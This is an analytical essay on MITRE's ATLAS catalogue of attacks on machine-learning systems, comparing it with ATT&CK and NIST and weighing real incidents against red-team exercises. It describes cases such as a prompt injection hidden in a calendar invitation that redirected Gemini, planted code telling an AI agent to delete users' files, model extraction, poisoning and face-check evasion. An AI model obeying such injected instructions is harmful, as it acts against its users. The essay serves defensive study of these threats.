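# Real attacks and red-team exercises as evidence for a catalogue of threats to machine learning

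## What is a threat catalogue for machine learning, and what is a case study in it?

A threat catalogue is a public, structured list of the ways adversaries attack a class of systems. Security teams use one to decide what to watch for and what to test, and to have a common name for what they find. The best-known catalogue for ordinary computers and networks is ATT&CK, run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversary behaviour grounded in real-world observations. The main catalogue for AI systems is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which MITRE also runs and modelled on ATT&CK.

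AI systems have their own catalogue because an attacker can defeat a machine-learning model without breaking into anything. For example, an attacker can beat a program that has learned from examples to detect harmful files by finding a harmful file that it misjudges. The program contains no written rule to get around, and there may be no bug to fix in the usual sense. ATT&CK was developed around hosts, networks and user accounts, whereas these attacks target the statistical model. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, CyberDefenders' guide for security analysts, adds that before ATLAS, accounts of attacks on machine learning were scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary. With a catalogue, a bank that finds someone copying its fraud model through repeated queries can look up the same numbered entry as its software supplier.

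### Tactics, techniques and procedures

ATLAS describes attacks at three levels, all taken from ATT&CK. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack. A technique is a general way of reaching that aim, and a procedure is the specific steps someone took in one case.

A 2020 attack by Microsoft's red team shows how the levels are related. (A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission.) The target was an internal model that allocated cloud resources automatically. According to CyberDefenders, the team queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched for inputs that the copy handled badly, and used those inputs to make the original approve requests it should have refused. That sequence of steps is the procedure, and building the copy is an instance of the technique Create Proxy AI Model, which belongs to the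 tactic AI Attack Staging, the preparation of an attack on a model.

One technique can serve several tactics. Release 2026.07 of the MITRE (2026) data file lists the technique Evade AI Model under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. Fooling a face-recognition check lets an attacker in, fooling a malware detector keeps the attacker hidden, and sometimes the model's wrong answer directly causes the harm.

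The same release has 16 tactics, which MITRE arranges as columns of a matrix, with the techniques listed under each. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The two that exist only in ATLAS are AI Attack Staging and AI Model Access. AI Model Access covers how an attacker gets to interact with a model, whether through a public interface, full knowledge of its internals, or the physical surroundings from which it collects data. Each technique also has a maturity label based on the strongest evidence for it.

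### Four types of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. In a 2020 interview with MITRE, Charles Clancy, then general manager of MITRE Labs, gave the standard example of a sticker on a stop sign, which can make a self-driving car's vision system mistake the sign for a speed limit sign.

Poisoning means altering the data a system learns from, so that the system misbehaves later. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with the public in 2016. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day.

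Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it and training another model on the answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had done this to its Claude models, using about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. The ATLAS entry "Google Photos AI Model Extraction" uses the term differently, for a case in which researchers from the company Skyld recovered the model files themselves from an Android app.

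Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's instructions. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach hid instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the victim asked Gemini, Google's assistant, about upcoming events, Gemini read the title. A later reply from the victim, even just "Thanks", triggered the instructions, and the researchers could delete calendar events or operate the lights and boiler in a connected home.

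Attackers combine these types with each other and with older methods. The Microsoft red team extracted a model to evade it. Microsoft reported in 2020 that stealing a model is usually a step towards evasion. It had also found attackers combining attacks on the model itself with phishing and movement from machine to machine inside a network.

### Case studies, incidents and exercises

A case study in ATLAS describes one attack step by step and matches the steps to techniques. Case studies are a large part of the evidence for the matrix. According to MITRE's release note *October 2021* (2021), technique pages have shown examples taken from the steps of case studies since that month. Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025) ("What is MITRE ATLAS?") points out that ATLAS has case studies in place of ATT&CK's sections on adversary groups, their software and their campaigns.

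The term "case study" invites a misunderstanding. To most readers a case study of an attack suggests that an adversary attacked a victim. ATLAS uses the term for that and also for something quite different:

- An incident is an attack by an adversary on a system in use, against its owner's wishes. People also call this an attack in the wild.
- An exercise is an attack that a red team or a group of researchers stages to show that it works, without intent to profit or do harm.

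Anyone weighing evidence should therefore check whether a case study describes an incident or an exercise, because the label "case study" hardly indicates whether adversaries carry out the attack it describes.

Specialists also blur the difference between real attacks and red-team exercises. CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, in a guide that opens with the Microsoft exercise. Civic Tech Field Guide's one-sentence directory entry, *MITRE ATLAS*, is more accurate because it mentions both observations of real-world attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. The loose usage dates from the start of the project. In its 2020 announcement, Microsoft advertised the new framework as "Grounded in real attacks on ML Systems" and then explained that it and MITRE had vetted the contents as effective against production systems (systems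 in actual use). An attack can be effective against such a system before any adversary has tried it, so "real" in that announcement describes the target at least as much as the attacker.

MITRE's data file classifies each case study in a field named "type", whose value is either Incident or Exercise. Other fields give the actor, the target and the date, and an incident also has a reporter, the organisation that made the attack known. The SafeBreach calendar attack is an Exercise, with SafeBreach as the actor and no reporter, since the attackers published their own work. In one Incident, somebody altered brand logos on phishing pages to evade a commercial detector that used machine learning. The file lists the actor as unknown and the reporter as Norton Research Group. The altered logos fooled the component that compared pages by appearance, but other components still caught the pages.

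Software can check whether a case study follows the format. MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, the guide to the project's files, describes an earlier version of the format, for which the ATLAS website checked each uploaded case study against a schema (a formal template).

What decides the type, to judge by the entries, is who acted and with what purpose. Success does not decide it, and neither does the presence of real victims. Four cases near the boundary make this clearer than the definitions do:

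- In July 2025 somebody slipped code into an Amazon programming assistant that told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon says that a syntax error stopped the code from running. The case is an incident.
- Check Point Research, part of a security company, found a piece of malware named Skynet that contained a prompt injection against AI-based malware detectors. The malware was an unfinished prototype, and the injection failed on the models that the researchers tried. This is also an incident.
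- ProKYC is a tool, on sale to criminals, that makes fake identity documents and deepfake videos to get past the identity checks of financial services. MITRE labels the case an incident, yet the steps in it describe how a buyer could use the tool and not one particular fraud.
- The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned add-on for the AI assistant ClawdBot (now OpenClaw), and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. He used his access only to warn them, and the case is an exercise.

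So ATLAS can label a case an incident even if it harmed nobody, and an exercise even if it ran on the machines of people who never agreed to it. The ProKYC label seems the most debatable of the four, because evidence that criminals sell a tool is weaker than evidence of an attack with a known target. Still, the sale of the tool is evidence of criminal demand, which a laboratory demonstration cannot provide.

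### From the Threat Matrix to the current release

Microsoft and MITRE published the first version in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Eleven other organisations contributed, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus and the University of Toronto. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses beforehand, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. It had also found that security analysts generally thought of the risk as futuristic. The matrix was written for those analysts and laid out like ATT&CK so that they would not have to learn a new framework. Clancy, of MITRE, said in the same 2020 interview that people often overstate the risks of AI, and that AI is typically not the first avenue adversaries take, particularly against critical infrastructure.

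The catalogue got its own website in June 2021, under the name ATLAS, with 13 case studies. The table shows its growth since then. The first three rows come from MITRE's release notes, in order *June 2021* (2021), the note of October 2021, and *Updates* (2025). For May 2026, the numbers of tactics and techniques come from *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived summary of the data file, and the number of case studies comes from CyberDefenders. The number of case studies matches the numbering of the entries in MITRE's own file.

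| Release | Tactics | Techniques (without sub-techniques) | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 15 |
| September 2025 (version 5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 33 |
| May 2026 (version 2026.05) | 16 | 101 | 57 |

ATLAS thus gained 20 case studies in its first four years and 24 in the eight months after September 2025. More people were writing up cases, which alone would lengthen the list, so the jump does not measure how fast attacks are spreading. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a project, begun in 2024, in which companies such as CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Microsoft help MITRE extend the catalogue. The project produced more than 20 new case studies, made it easier for outsiders to submit their own, and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

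Because ATLAS has monthly releases, any total also goes out of date quickly, which explains much of the disagreement between guides to it. Release 2026.07, with entries dated up to 31 July 2026, has at least 67 case studies, judging by how they are numbered.

The type field lets readers count incidents and exercises separately. MITRE added the 38 case studies numbered AML.CS0028 to AML.CS0065 between April 2025 and July 2026. In release 2026.07, 11 of them are incidents and 27 are exercises, so about seven in ten record an attack that researchers or testers staged. The last eight in that range are all exercises. This count excludes the 28 older case studies, so the ratio for the whole catalogue may differ.

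Even the figure of 11 overstates how often adversaries attack machine-learning models. It includes three incidents that defenders should know about but in which nobody had to evade, poison or extract a model, or inject instructions into one. In two of them, adversaries used a language model as a tool against ordinary computers. One group, whose malware Microsoft named SesameOp, sent commands to a compromised machine through an OpenAI service. The other malware, LAMEHUG, which the Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025, used a language model to write the commands for collecting a victim's files. The entry attributes it to APT28, a group backed by the Russian state. In the third incident, thieves used stolen passwords and keys to run up bills on other people's accounts with AI services.

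## Why include attacks that no adversary has been seen to carry out?

MITRE's ATLAS includes attacks shown only in exercises as well as those that adversaries have carried out. ATT&CK is narrower and comes close to listing only what adversaries do. A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is wider than both and covers any attack that is possible in principle, whether or not anyone has tried it.

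### ATT&CK: what adversaries do

ATT&CK grew out of an experiment in detecting intruders. From 2010 MITRE ran a research environment called FMX on part of its corporate network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to catch them. The main measure of success was how well the defenders detected documented adversary behaviour, so both teams needed a list of that behaviour. MITRE wrote the first version of ATT&CK in 2013 and published it in 2015, with 96 techniques.

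According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), MITRE takes most of the material for its catalogue from public reports about suspected advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that stay inside a victim's network for a long time. Tying the catalogue to reported incidents keeps out theoretical techniques that adversaries are unlikely to use because the techniques are too difficult or achieve too little.

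The argument for this rule is mainly that defenders have limited time. Strom and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a defender to cover even every technique in ATT&CK, so each technique that nobody uses would take time away from one that somebody does. Reports of actual use also provide information that a demonstration can't, such as which groups use a technique and how common it is. Readers can check the evidence too, because MITRE accepts only open sources for its pages on adversary groups and refuses leaked or classified material. It also tells analysts not to assume that a group used a technique unless the report says so or the incident could not have happened any other way.

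In practice the rule is looser than "observed behaviour" suggests. Strom and colleagues list four categories of evidence that can support a technique:

- **Reported.** Public sources describe its use in the wild.
- **Reported, non-public.** Private sources describe its use, and public sources show that the technique exists.
- **Underreported.** Adversaries are probably using it, but nobody reports this, or the evidence is circumstantial and too sensitive to share. MITRE judges how credible the source is.
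- **Unreported.** No source of any kind describes its use. The technique may come from published red-team research, and MITRE judges how useful it is and how likely adversaries are to adopt it.

So even the strictest of the three rules lets in some attacks that no adversary has been seen to carry out. Strom and colleagues give two reasons. First, the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, yet a victim can often describe the technique to MITRE without revealing anything damaging. Second, adversaries are known to adopt published research. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page for ATT&CK adds that adversaries often start using new techniques quickly, but it limits the exception to research that closely matches what adversaries commonly do.

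In ATT&CK, MITRE is stricter about examples than about techniques. A procedure is by definition something seen in the wild, and technique pages list procedures separately. A technique that came from research alone should therefore have no procedure examples, and a reader can see that on its page. ATLAS, however, can list a red team's steps as examples in the same way as a criminal's.

Strom and colleagues discuss SQL injection, in which an attacker sends database commands through a badly secured web page. Adversaries have often used it to break into public web servers. It could also help an intruder move around inside a network, but few reports describe this. MITRE mentioned SQL injection under an existing technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, as a way into exposed servers. It left out the use inside networks because there was no good data on it.

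This caution delays additions to the catalogue. ATT&CK's early tactics were based on adversaries who steal information. MITRE added the tactic Impact, for attacks that destroy data or disrupt systems, only in 2019. Strom and colleagues attribute the addition to the rise of targeted ransomware, disk-wiping attacks and similar incidents. Anyone who planned their defences from the tactics in the 2018 edition would have found none that covered ransomware's main effect.

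In the March 2020 edition, Strom and colleagues also considered fields with little or no intelligence about adversaries, with building control systems as a possible example. A catalogue for such a field may need a lot of theoretical or red-team material. They thought that this could be valid and useful, but they would not call the result an ATT&CK model, because ATT&CK depends on techniques having been used in the wild. Machine learning fits their description of such a field well, and Microsoft and MITRE published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix for it in October 2020.

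### ATLAS: what adversaries do and what testers have shown

MITRE's *ATLAS*, a short description kept with the original matrix, lists three sources for the catalogue: real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and "the state of the possible from academic research". MITRE's fact sheet lists only the first two, as does MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) when it introduces that year's new case studies. The most likely reason for the difference is that research papers mainly serve as evidence for the catalogue's techniques, while its case studies come from incidents and exercises.

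The conditions for a new case were clearest at the start. On MITRE's *Case Studies Page* for the 2020 matrix, contributors were to consider three points before submitting an attack:

1. It exploits a vulnerability that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system. In other words, something secret leaks, something correct becomes wrong, or something stops working.
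2. The target was a production, commercial system, either a cloud service or a model built into a device.
3. The contributor has permission to share the information or has already published it.

None of these conditions concerns who attacked or why. The second matters most and provides the best argument for the ATLAS rule. An attack on a commercial product has overcome obstacles that may not exist in a laboratory, so a defender with a similar product has good reason to take it seriously even if the attacker was a researcher.

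A catalogue with the third condition would probably contain more exercises than incidents even if the two were equally common. Researchers can nearly always publish their own work, whereas a company that has suffered an attack has to decide to tell people about it.

Going by their descriptions, adversaries or hostile users carried out three of the first 11 cases, and researchers or red teams carried out the other eight. This ratio doesn't measure how often adversaries attack, because MITRE chose the cases to cover different attacks and different kinds of attacker and system. Some cases met the conditions only loosely. In one, researchers rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from public documentation, which is not really an attack on a production system. In another, a researcher got into the private code of the face-recognition company Clearview AI through a misconfigured login, and MITRE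 noted that the case involved no adversarial machine learning.

### NIST: what is possible

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that NIST publishes as AI 100-2, do not collect cases at all. They classify attacks by five properties:

- the type of AI system, predictive (such as a classifier) or generative (such as a chatbot)
- the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, for example training or deployment
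- the attacker's goals, meaning the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate
- the attacker's capabilities and access
- the attacker's knowledge of the learning process and beyond

An attack doesn't need to have happened to be included in the taxonomy, although the taxonomy has subsections on real-world evasion and poisoning.

NIST's index is useful to people who have to make decisions before there is any history of attacks. For example, a company about to train a model on data from the public can ask what an outsider who controls some of that data could achieve. The index lists data poisoning as a violation of availability if the outsider wants the whole model to perform badly, and targeted poisoning as a violation of integrity if the outsider wants it to get particular inputs wrong. These answers hold whether or not anyone has been caught carrying out either attack. They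 also don't depend on victims' willingness to disclose attacks, which limits both of MITRE's catalogues. Companies that use NIST's names for attacks can also combine their incident counts.

The weakness is that a classification doesn't show how likely each attack is. NIST's index for generative systems lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, which shows what an attacker could achieve with it but not how often attackers try. The taxonomy is also incomplete, although its approach might suggest otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, and describe their terms and categories as a starting point. In practice, the taxonomy includes attacks that somebody has thought of and usually written about.

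### The argument for combining sources

Microsoft and MITRE never set out the argument for a mixed catalogue in one place, but it can be put together from what they and Strom and colleagues wrote:

1. Few attacks on machine-learning systems become public.
2. Defenders need a warning before the first public incident.
3. Research papers alone don't show which attacks work on whole systems.
4. Therefore a catalogue should contain incidents, add attacks that testers have staged on real systems, and use academic research to fill in the rest.

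The main objection is that such a list presents possible attacks as actual threats. A security analyst who sees a hundred techniques in a matrix that looks like ATT&CK may assume that adversaries use all of them. The objection affects each premise differently.

**On the available evidence, few attacks become public.** According to Microsoft, a machine-learning component of a commercial system first received a CVE, an entry in the public register of software flaws, in 2020. Microsoft also wrote that attacks on commercial machine-learning systems had increased notably over the previous four years, but it gave no figures, so outsiders could not check the claim.

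Strom and colleagues give two possible reasons why reported attacks are scarce. Either nobody collects and reports the data, or no adversaries are active in the field. If attacks happen but stay secret, exercises supply examples missing from the record. If adversaries are getting what they want through phishing and don't need to fool a model, exercises fill the catalogue with attacks that few people need to worry about yet. Clancy's remark in 2020 that AI is typically not the first avenue adversaries take fits the second explanation. We can't tell from the public record which explanation is right, so the absence of incidents is only weak evidence of safety, but it also gives no reason to think any particular attack is more likely.

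**Defenders need a warning before the first public incident.** The history of the Impact tactic supports this, and so does a more recent example from machine learning. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, December 2025) summarises research in which 10 million to 100 million queries were enough to reproduce over 90% of a commercial language model's accuracy on certain tasks. Two months later, Anthropic reported copying of Claude that took about 16 million queries. A defender who had read the research would have known roughly what volume of traffic to look for.

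One success doesn't show how many warnings were false, however. MITRE's claim that new techniques are soon used in real attacks is about research that resembles what adversaries already do, and much research on machine learning doesn't. Microsoft dates academic warnings about attacks on these systems to 2004. Sixteen years later, the matrix it launched with MITRE had three cases involving adversaries or hostile users. Secrecy surely explains some of that gap, and the first 11 cases were only a selection. Still, anyone who expected published attacks to lead to public incidents within a year or two would have been wrong about most of them. If only research supports an entry, I would therefore think about a defence but not buy one on that basis.

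The strongest premise is that research papers alone don't show which attacks work on whole systems. A paper that covers only the model leaves out phishing and the other ordinary steps that Microsoft found attackers using. In one of the first 11 cases, Microsoft's red team needed a valid account, the model file and the training data before it could look for inputs that would fool an internal Azure service. Defenders can learn from this case that protecting the account and the files would have made the attack much harder.

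An exercise on a real system thus answers part of the objection. Strom and colleagues say that a theoretical technique may never appear in the wild because it is difficult or has little use. A successful exercise is good evidence of how difficult the technique is, at least for an attacker with the same skill and access as the red team. It is poor evidence of how useful the technique is, because the red team's goal is to demonstrate the attack, while a criminal needs it to pay better than the alternatives.

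The argument for combining real attacks with red-team exercises therefore holds despite the objection, but only for a catalogue that shows the evidence behind each entry. That information is easily lost. MITRE wrote that its first 11 cases demonstrate attacks "being seen in-the-wild", but this was true of only three. Vassilev and colleagues write that altered images have caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes, without saying in that sentence whether an adversary or a researcher altered the images. MITRE has since responded to the problem by adding a filter to the ATLAS matrix that separates emerging threats from mature ones.

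### What each rule leaves out

The table applies the three rules to five kinds of attack. For ATLAS it uses the 2020 conditions for case studies.

| Kind of attack | ATT&CK | ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary attacks, and the victim publishes the details | Admits it | Admits it as a case study | Covers the type of attack, not the case |
| An adversary attacks, and the victim tells MITRE in confidence | Can use it to support a technique | Excludes the case without permission to share | No effect |
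| A red team defeats a commercial system and publishes the details | Can admit the technique if adversaries are likely to use it | Admits it as a case study | Covers the type of attack, not the case |
| Researchers publish an attack that works in a laboratory | Can admit the technique if adversaries are likely to use it | Can use it to support a technique, but not as a case study | Covers the type of attack |
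| An adversary uses a new attack that nobody else knows about | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last row shows a limit on all three. Adding exercises and research helps cover known attacks that lack public incidents, but it helps cover an attack that an adversary has invented privately only if a researcher happens to think of the same one.

Researchers can more easily investigate how many public attacks ATLAS misses. Foundjem and colleagues compared ATLAS with two other sources. They started from the 26 case studies, covering 2016 to 2024, that ATLAS had when they collected their data.

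Their first comparison was with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and failures involving AI. They searched it using keywords such as "attack" and software that measures text similarity, then checked the results against the linked reports. They found 254 attacks from 2018 to 2024, only 18 of which involved tactics or techniques from ATLAS or ATT&CK. After removing duplicates, they had 12 attacks that ATLAS did not include.

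A stricter count would leave perhaps half a dozen of the 12 additions to the list of 26, several of them researchers' work, so the gap is less serious than 12 missing cases would be. Six of the additions concern attempts to fool or manipulate a model, two involving Tesla's driver-assistance system and four involving prompt injection. The two Tesla records appear to describe the same research by Tencent's Keen Security Lab, and one of the prompt-injection records is a research paper. Most of the other six have little to do with attacks on machine learning. They include a bank fraud in which criminals used AI to clone a voice, and the theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by software on a blockchain. Foundjem and colleagues could not name a target model for the DAO theft.

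The comparison also can't show whether the list of techniques is complete. The team kept only records that matched techniques already in ATLAS or ATT&CK, so it would have discarded an attack of an entirely new kind along with the irrelevant results. The 12 missing examples therefore all use known techniques.

The second comparison was with academic literature. Foundjem and colleagues began with 14 well-known papers and had a language model write a search query, which returned 4,820 articles. They drew a random sample of 300 and used a system built on GPT-4o to extract the attacks described in them. The result was 55 distinct threats. Among those that they consider absent from ATLAS are:

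- automated jailbreaking, in which software writes prompts that get past a chatbot's safety rules
- poisoning of federated learning, where many participants train a model together without pooling their data
- hidden backdoors in diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators
- theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces

This list also calls for caution. The paper describes model theft and the leakage of memorised training data as beyond ATLAS's coverage, yet it assigns both to techniques in MITRE's frameworks. ATLAS may instead have lacked a case or a more specific description of them. The query contained established terms such as "data poisoning" and "backdoor attack", which favours attacks that already have a name. ATLAS had grown to 33 case studies by September 2025, three months before the paper appeared, so some of the gaps may have closed by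 then.

Even so, the difference between the two results supports a mixed catalogue. A search of a large incident database found a handful of relevant attacks that ATLAS lacked, while a 6% sample of the literature produced 55 threats. A catalogue limited to incidents would be very short and leave out much of what researchers know how to do.

The same paper also shows how adding the sources together can mislead readers. Foundjem and colleagues combine the 26 cases, the 12 records and the 55 threats from the literature, and in one place call the total "93 real-world ML attack scenarios", though more than half come from academic articles. Elsewhere they attribute 78 "documented incidents" to six families of attacks on language models, twice as many as the cases they took from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database combined. A reader who saw either number in a summary couldn't tell how few of these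 attacks an adversary had carried out.

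## What do attacks by real adversaries show?

In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, MITRE labels 18 of the 68 case studies as incidents. The label looks wrong for the Clearview AI case, where the actors were researchers at spiderSilk who found exposed files, and the entry records no harm from what they did with them. The other 17 cases date from 2016 to early 2026. They are too few to establish rates or trends, but they contain facts that no exercise can produce, especially what the attackers wanted and how much effort they made to get it.

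### Three early incidents

The earliest incident is the March 2016 attack on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft had put Tay on Twitter to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Hostile users worked together to send it racist and offensive messages, using a "repeat after me" command that made it repeat anything they said. According to MITRE, Tay then began to use such language unprompted with people who had taken no part in the attack. Microsoft withdrew the chatbot and apologised publicly.

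The attackers needed no stolen password and no knowledge of the model's design, and nobody has reported that they gained anything beyond the spectacle. Only Tay's learning from strangers was specific to machine learning, since the repeat command would have embarrassed Microsoft in a scripted chatbot too. MITRE does not record how many of the offensive tweets Tay had learned to write and how many it merely repeated, so the best-known poisoning case may be partly the result of including that command. It is also unclear who the attackers were. MITRE blamed average Twitter users in its 2020 account, but in its current data it names users of 4chan, an anonymous message board.

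Ten years later, Tay still comes first among the prominent real-world cases in a data-poisoning memorandum by INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies. The next case, from 2023, concerns Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of training images. It probably refers to research that showed such datasets could be poisoned, and ATLAS classes that research as an exercise. If so, real poisoning incidents are so scarce that the second entry on a list of them is research.

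ATLAS includes another poisoning incident, from 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. They traced it to a burst of uploads to VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files and security companies share the results. The files had equivalent text strings and the same compile time (the recorded moment when a program was built), and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Somebody had run one ransomware sample through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce variants. Most of the variants would not run, yet several security companies began to classify them as that ransomware.

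MITRE concludes that the variants poisoned training data for detection models, but the evidence does not quite establish this. It shows that junk files received the ransomware label, but the entry mentions no model that later missed real ransomware or blocked harmless files. Nobody knows who uploaded the variants or why. The uploader may have wanted to spoil the training data, but someone testing metame or comparing antivirus products would have left much the same evidence.

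Two people in China had a plainer motive. From 2018 they ran a fraud that depended on getting past the face-recognition check of the Shanghai government's tax office, and they reportedly collected $77 million. MITRE describes the method as follows:

1. They obtained identity details and high-definition face photographs from an online black market.
2. They registered accounts in the tax system with the victims' details.
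3. They bought cheap customised phones and obtained modified Android software and a virtual camera app.
4. They used another program to turn the still photographs into videos, with effects such as blinking.
5. When the tax system asked the phone for a live picture, the virtual camera app supplied the video.
6. With the accounts verified, they sent invoices to supposed clients in the name of a shell company.

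Only steps 4 and 5 involve machine learning. Even in those steps, the face matcher arguably did its job, because the face in the video was that of the person named on the account. The check for a live person failed, and so did the assumption that a phone's video comes from its camera. The tax office could not have fixed either problem by buying a more accurate face matcher. ATLAS lists the step under Evade AI Model.

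In 2020 MITRE published a description of much the same method without a city, a sum of money or a source. The present entry adds the Shanghai fraud and cites a single *Wall Street Journal* article, without explaining how anyone established that the fraud used this method. It also omits the number of accounts the pair opened.

### Attacks on agents and stolen access to models

More recent attackers have often targeted the software and accounts around a language model. On 13 July 2025, for example, a GitHub user called lkmanka58 used an access token with overly broad permissions to add destructive code to Amazon's programming assistant, Amazon Q Developer. The code would have started an AI agent on the machine of anyone using the assistant, let it use every tool without asking permission, and given it instructions in plain English. Amazon included the code in a release on 17 July, identified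 the problem on 23 July, and had withdrawn the release by 25 July.

The intruder used an ordinary software supply-chain attack, tampering with a product before victims installed it. Only the payload, which relied on an agent, was new. Somebody who can put code into a popular extension can delete files with ordinary commands, but an agent could have searched each machine for cloud accounts and worked out the commands itself. According to Amazon, the code never ran, so there is no evidence of how well this would have worked. The intruder had no reported gain, and MITRE gives no motive.

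An attack on people who used AI agents to send email did succeed. Customers of Postmark, an email delivery service, can connect an agent to it through an MCP server, a program that gives agents access to an outside tool. Someone registered the name postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages, and at first published working, harmless versions. Once the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the impostor released a version that added their own address to the blind-copy line of every email the tool sent. The security company Koi reported the case, which MITRE dates to September 2025.

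The agent sent the email its user had asked for, and the tool sent a copy to the thief, who did not have to deceive a model. Criminals can build trust in any kind of software package and then release a malicious update, so this attack involved AI mainly because the victims had handed their email to an agent. The thief's identity is unknown, and so is the number of victims, because weekly download counts do not measure how many people upgraded to the malicious version and kept using it.

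The group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 stole access to generative AI models. Its members collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts for AI services, including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft provides OpenAI's models. They also built tools that got around the models' safety restrictions. MITRE describes three roles in the operation. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, and users generated the forbidden content, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. MITRE dates the activity to December 2024, and Microsoft announced legal action the following month.

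Unlike the theft of credentials, the tools for bypassing safeguards were specific to AI. The division of labour is also useful evidence, because it suggests enough demand for some people to specialise in supplying others. A red team can't learn this by bypassing the same safeguards. The description doesn't include how many accounts were stolen or how much the providers earned.

### Motive, cost and ordinary intrusion

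The attackers in the 17 incidents had a wide range of motives. Fraudsters wanted money, Tay's attackers wanted to deface a chatbot, and the group behind the SesameOp malware was spying. According to Anthropic, the attackers who copied Claude wanted its skill at tasks such as coding and using tools. But MITRE lists the actor as unknown in nine of the 17 entries, so the motive in those cases is a guess based on what the attacker did. That guess is easy when the attacker took money or computing power, but nearly impossible in the VirusTotal case.

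Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with newly gathered cases into a database of 32 AI security incidents. That is nearly twice as many as the 17 in ATLAS, though the two collections may use different criteria. They analysed the attackers' targets and goals, the causes, and what might have prevented each attack. Here too, published accounts left out so much about the company and the AI application that the team could not investigate motives thoroughly.

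Many of the incidents stemmed from a failure to follow established practice in security or privacy-protecting technologies. Defenders can take this as good news, since many of these attacks exploited weaknesses that already had remedies. For direct attacks on the AI itself, Grosse and colleagues suggest that access control may help somewhat, but they found little scientific work on what best practice would be. Any such collection probably over-represents ordinary intrusions, because investigators know what a stolen password looks like but may not recognise a poisoned dataset, so the incidents don't show that most attacks on AI systems have ordinary causes.

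ATLAS includes an extreme case of an ordinary security weakness in Ray, open-source software for spreading AI work across many machines. Ray's job interface runs whatever code it receives, with no login. Researchers at the company Oligo found that for at least seven months, attackers had been exploiting Ray clusters exposed to the internet. The attackers gained the victims' computing power and a chance to steal valuable information, without needing to know anything about machine learning. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, says it left out the login by design because Ray is meant to run inside a safe network. Because Anyscale disputes that this is a flaw, automated scans of a company's code don't report it.

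Incidents are also the only source of actual losses, but the figures in MITRE's data measure quite different things:

| Incident | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax fraud, from 2018 | $77 million | Money the two fraudsters collected |
| False unemployment claims in California, 2020–2021 | At least $3.4 million | Payments one man received |
| Use of cloud-hosted models with stolen credentials, 2024 | Up to $46,000 a day | Worst-case estimate for one Claude 2.x model |
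| Hijacked Ray clusters, from September 2023 | Nearly $1 billion | Estimated value of the compromised machines |

Only the first two figures are sums that criminals reportedly received. The Ray figure isn't a loss, since the owners still had their machines.

The Californian fraud also shows that a profitable attack can require little equipment. A man filed at least 180 false claims by getting past the automated identity checks of the company ID.me. He made fake driving licences from stolen personal details and photographs of himself in various wigs. ID.me compared the photograph on each licence with a new selfie, for which he wore the same wig. As in Shanghai, the comparison was arguably correct, because both pictures showed the same man, but the system wrongly accepted the fake licence.

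These two frauds prove that criminals get past face checks and profit from it. ATLAS has no such proof for prompt injection, as the 17 descriptions include no successful prompt injection by an adversary. The one in the Skynet malware failed in the researchers' tests, and the instructions planted in Amazon's extension never ran. Researchers have made prompt injection work on several commercial assistants, including Gemini, so technical difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the lack of recorded successes by adversaries. Criminals may have had easier ways to earn money, or they may have succeeded without anyone noticing or reporting it.

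### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much academic research on evasion assumes a more technical attacker than the man with the wigs, one who computes gradients. A gradient shows how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For an image, it shows which pixels to alter, and by how little, to change the model's answer. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, or to a copy that behaves similarly.

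*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compares this research with what companies see in practice. The team, which included both academics and practitioners, wrote it because practitioners remained sceptical of the whole field even after thousands of papers had shown that models were vulnerable.

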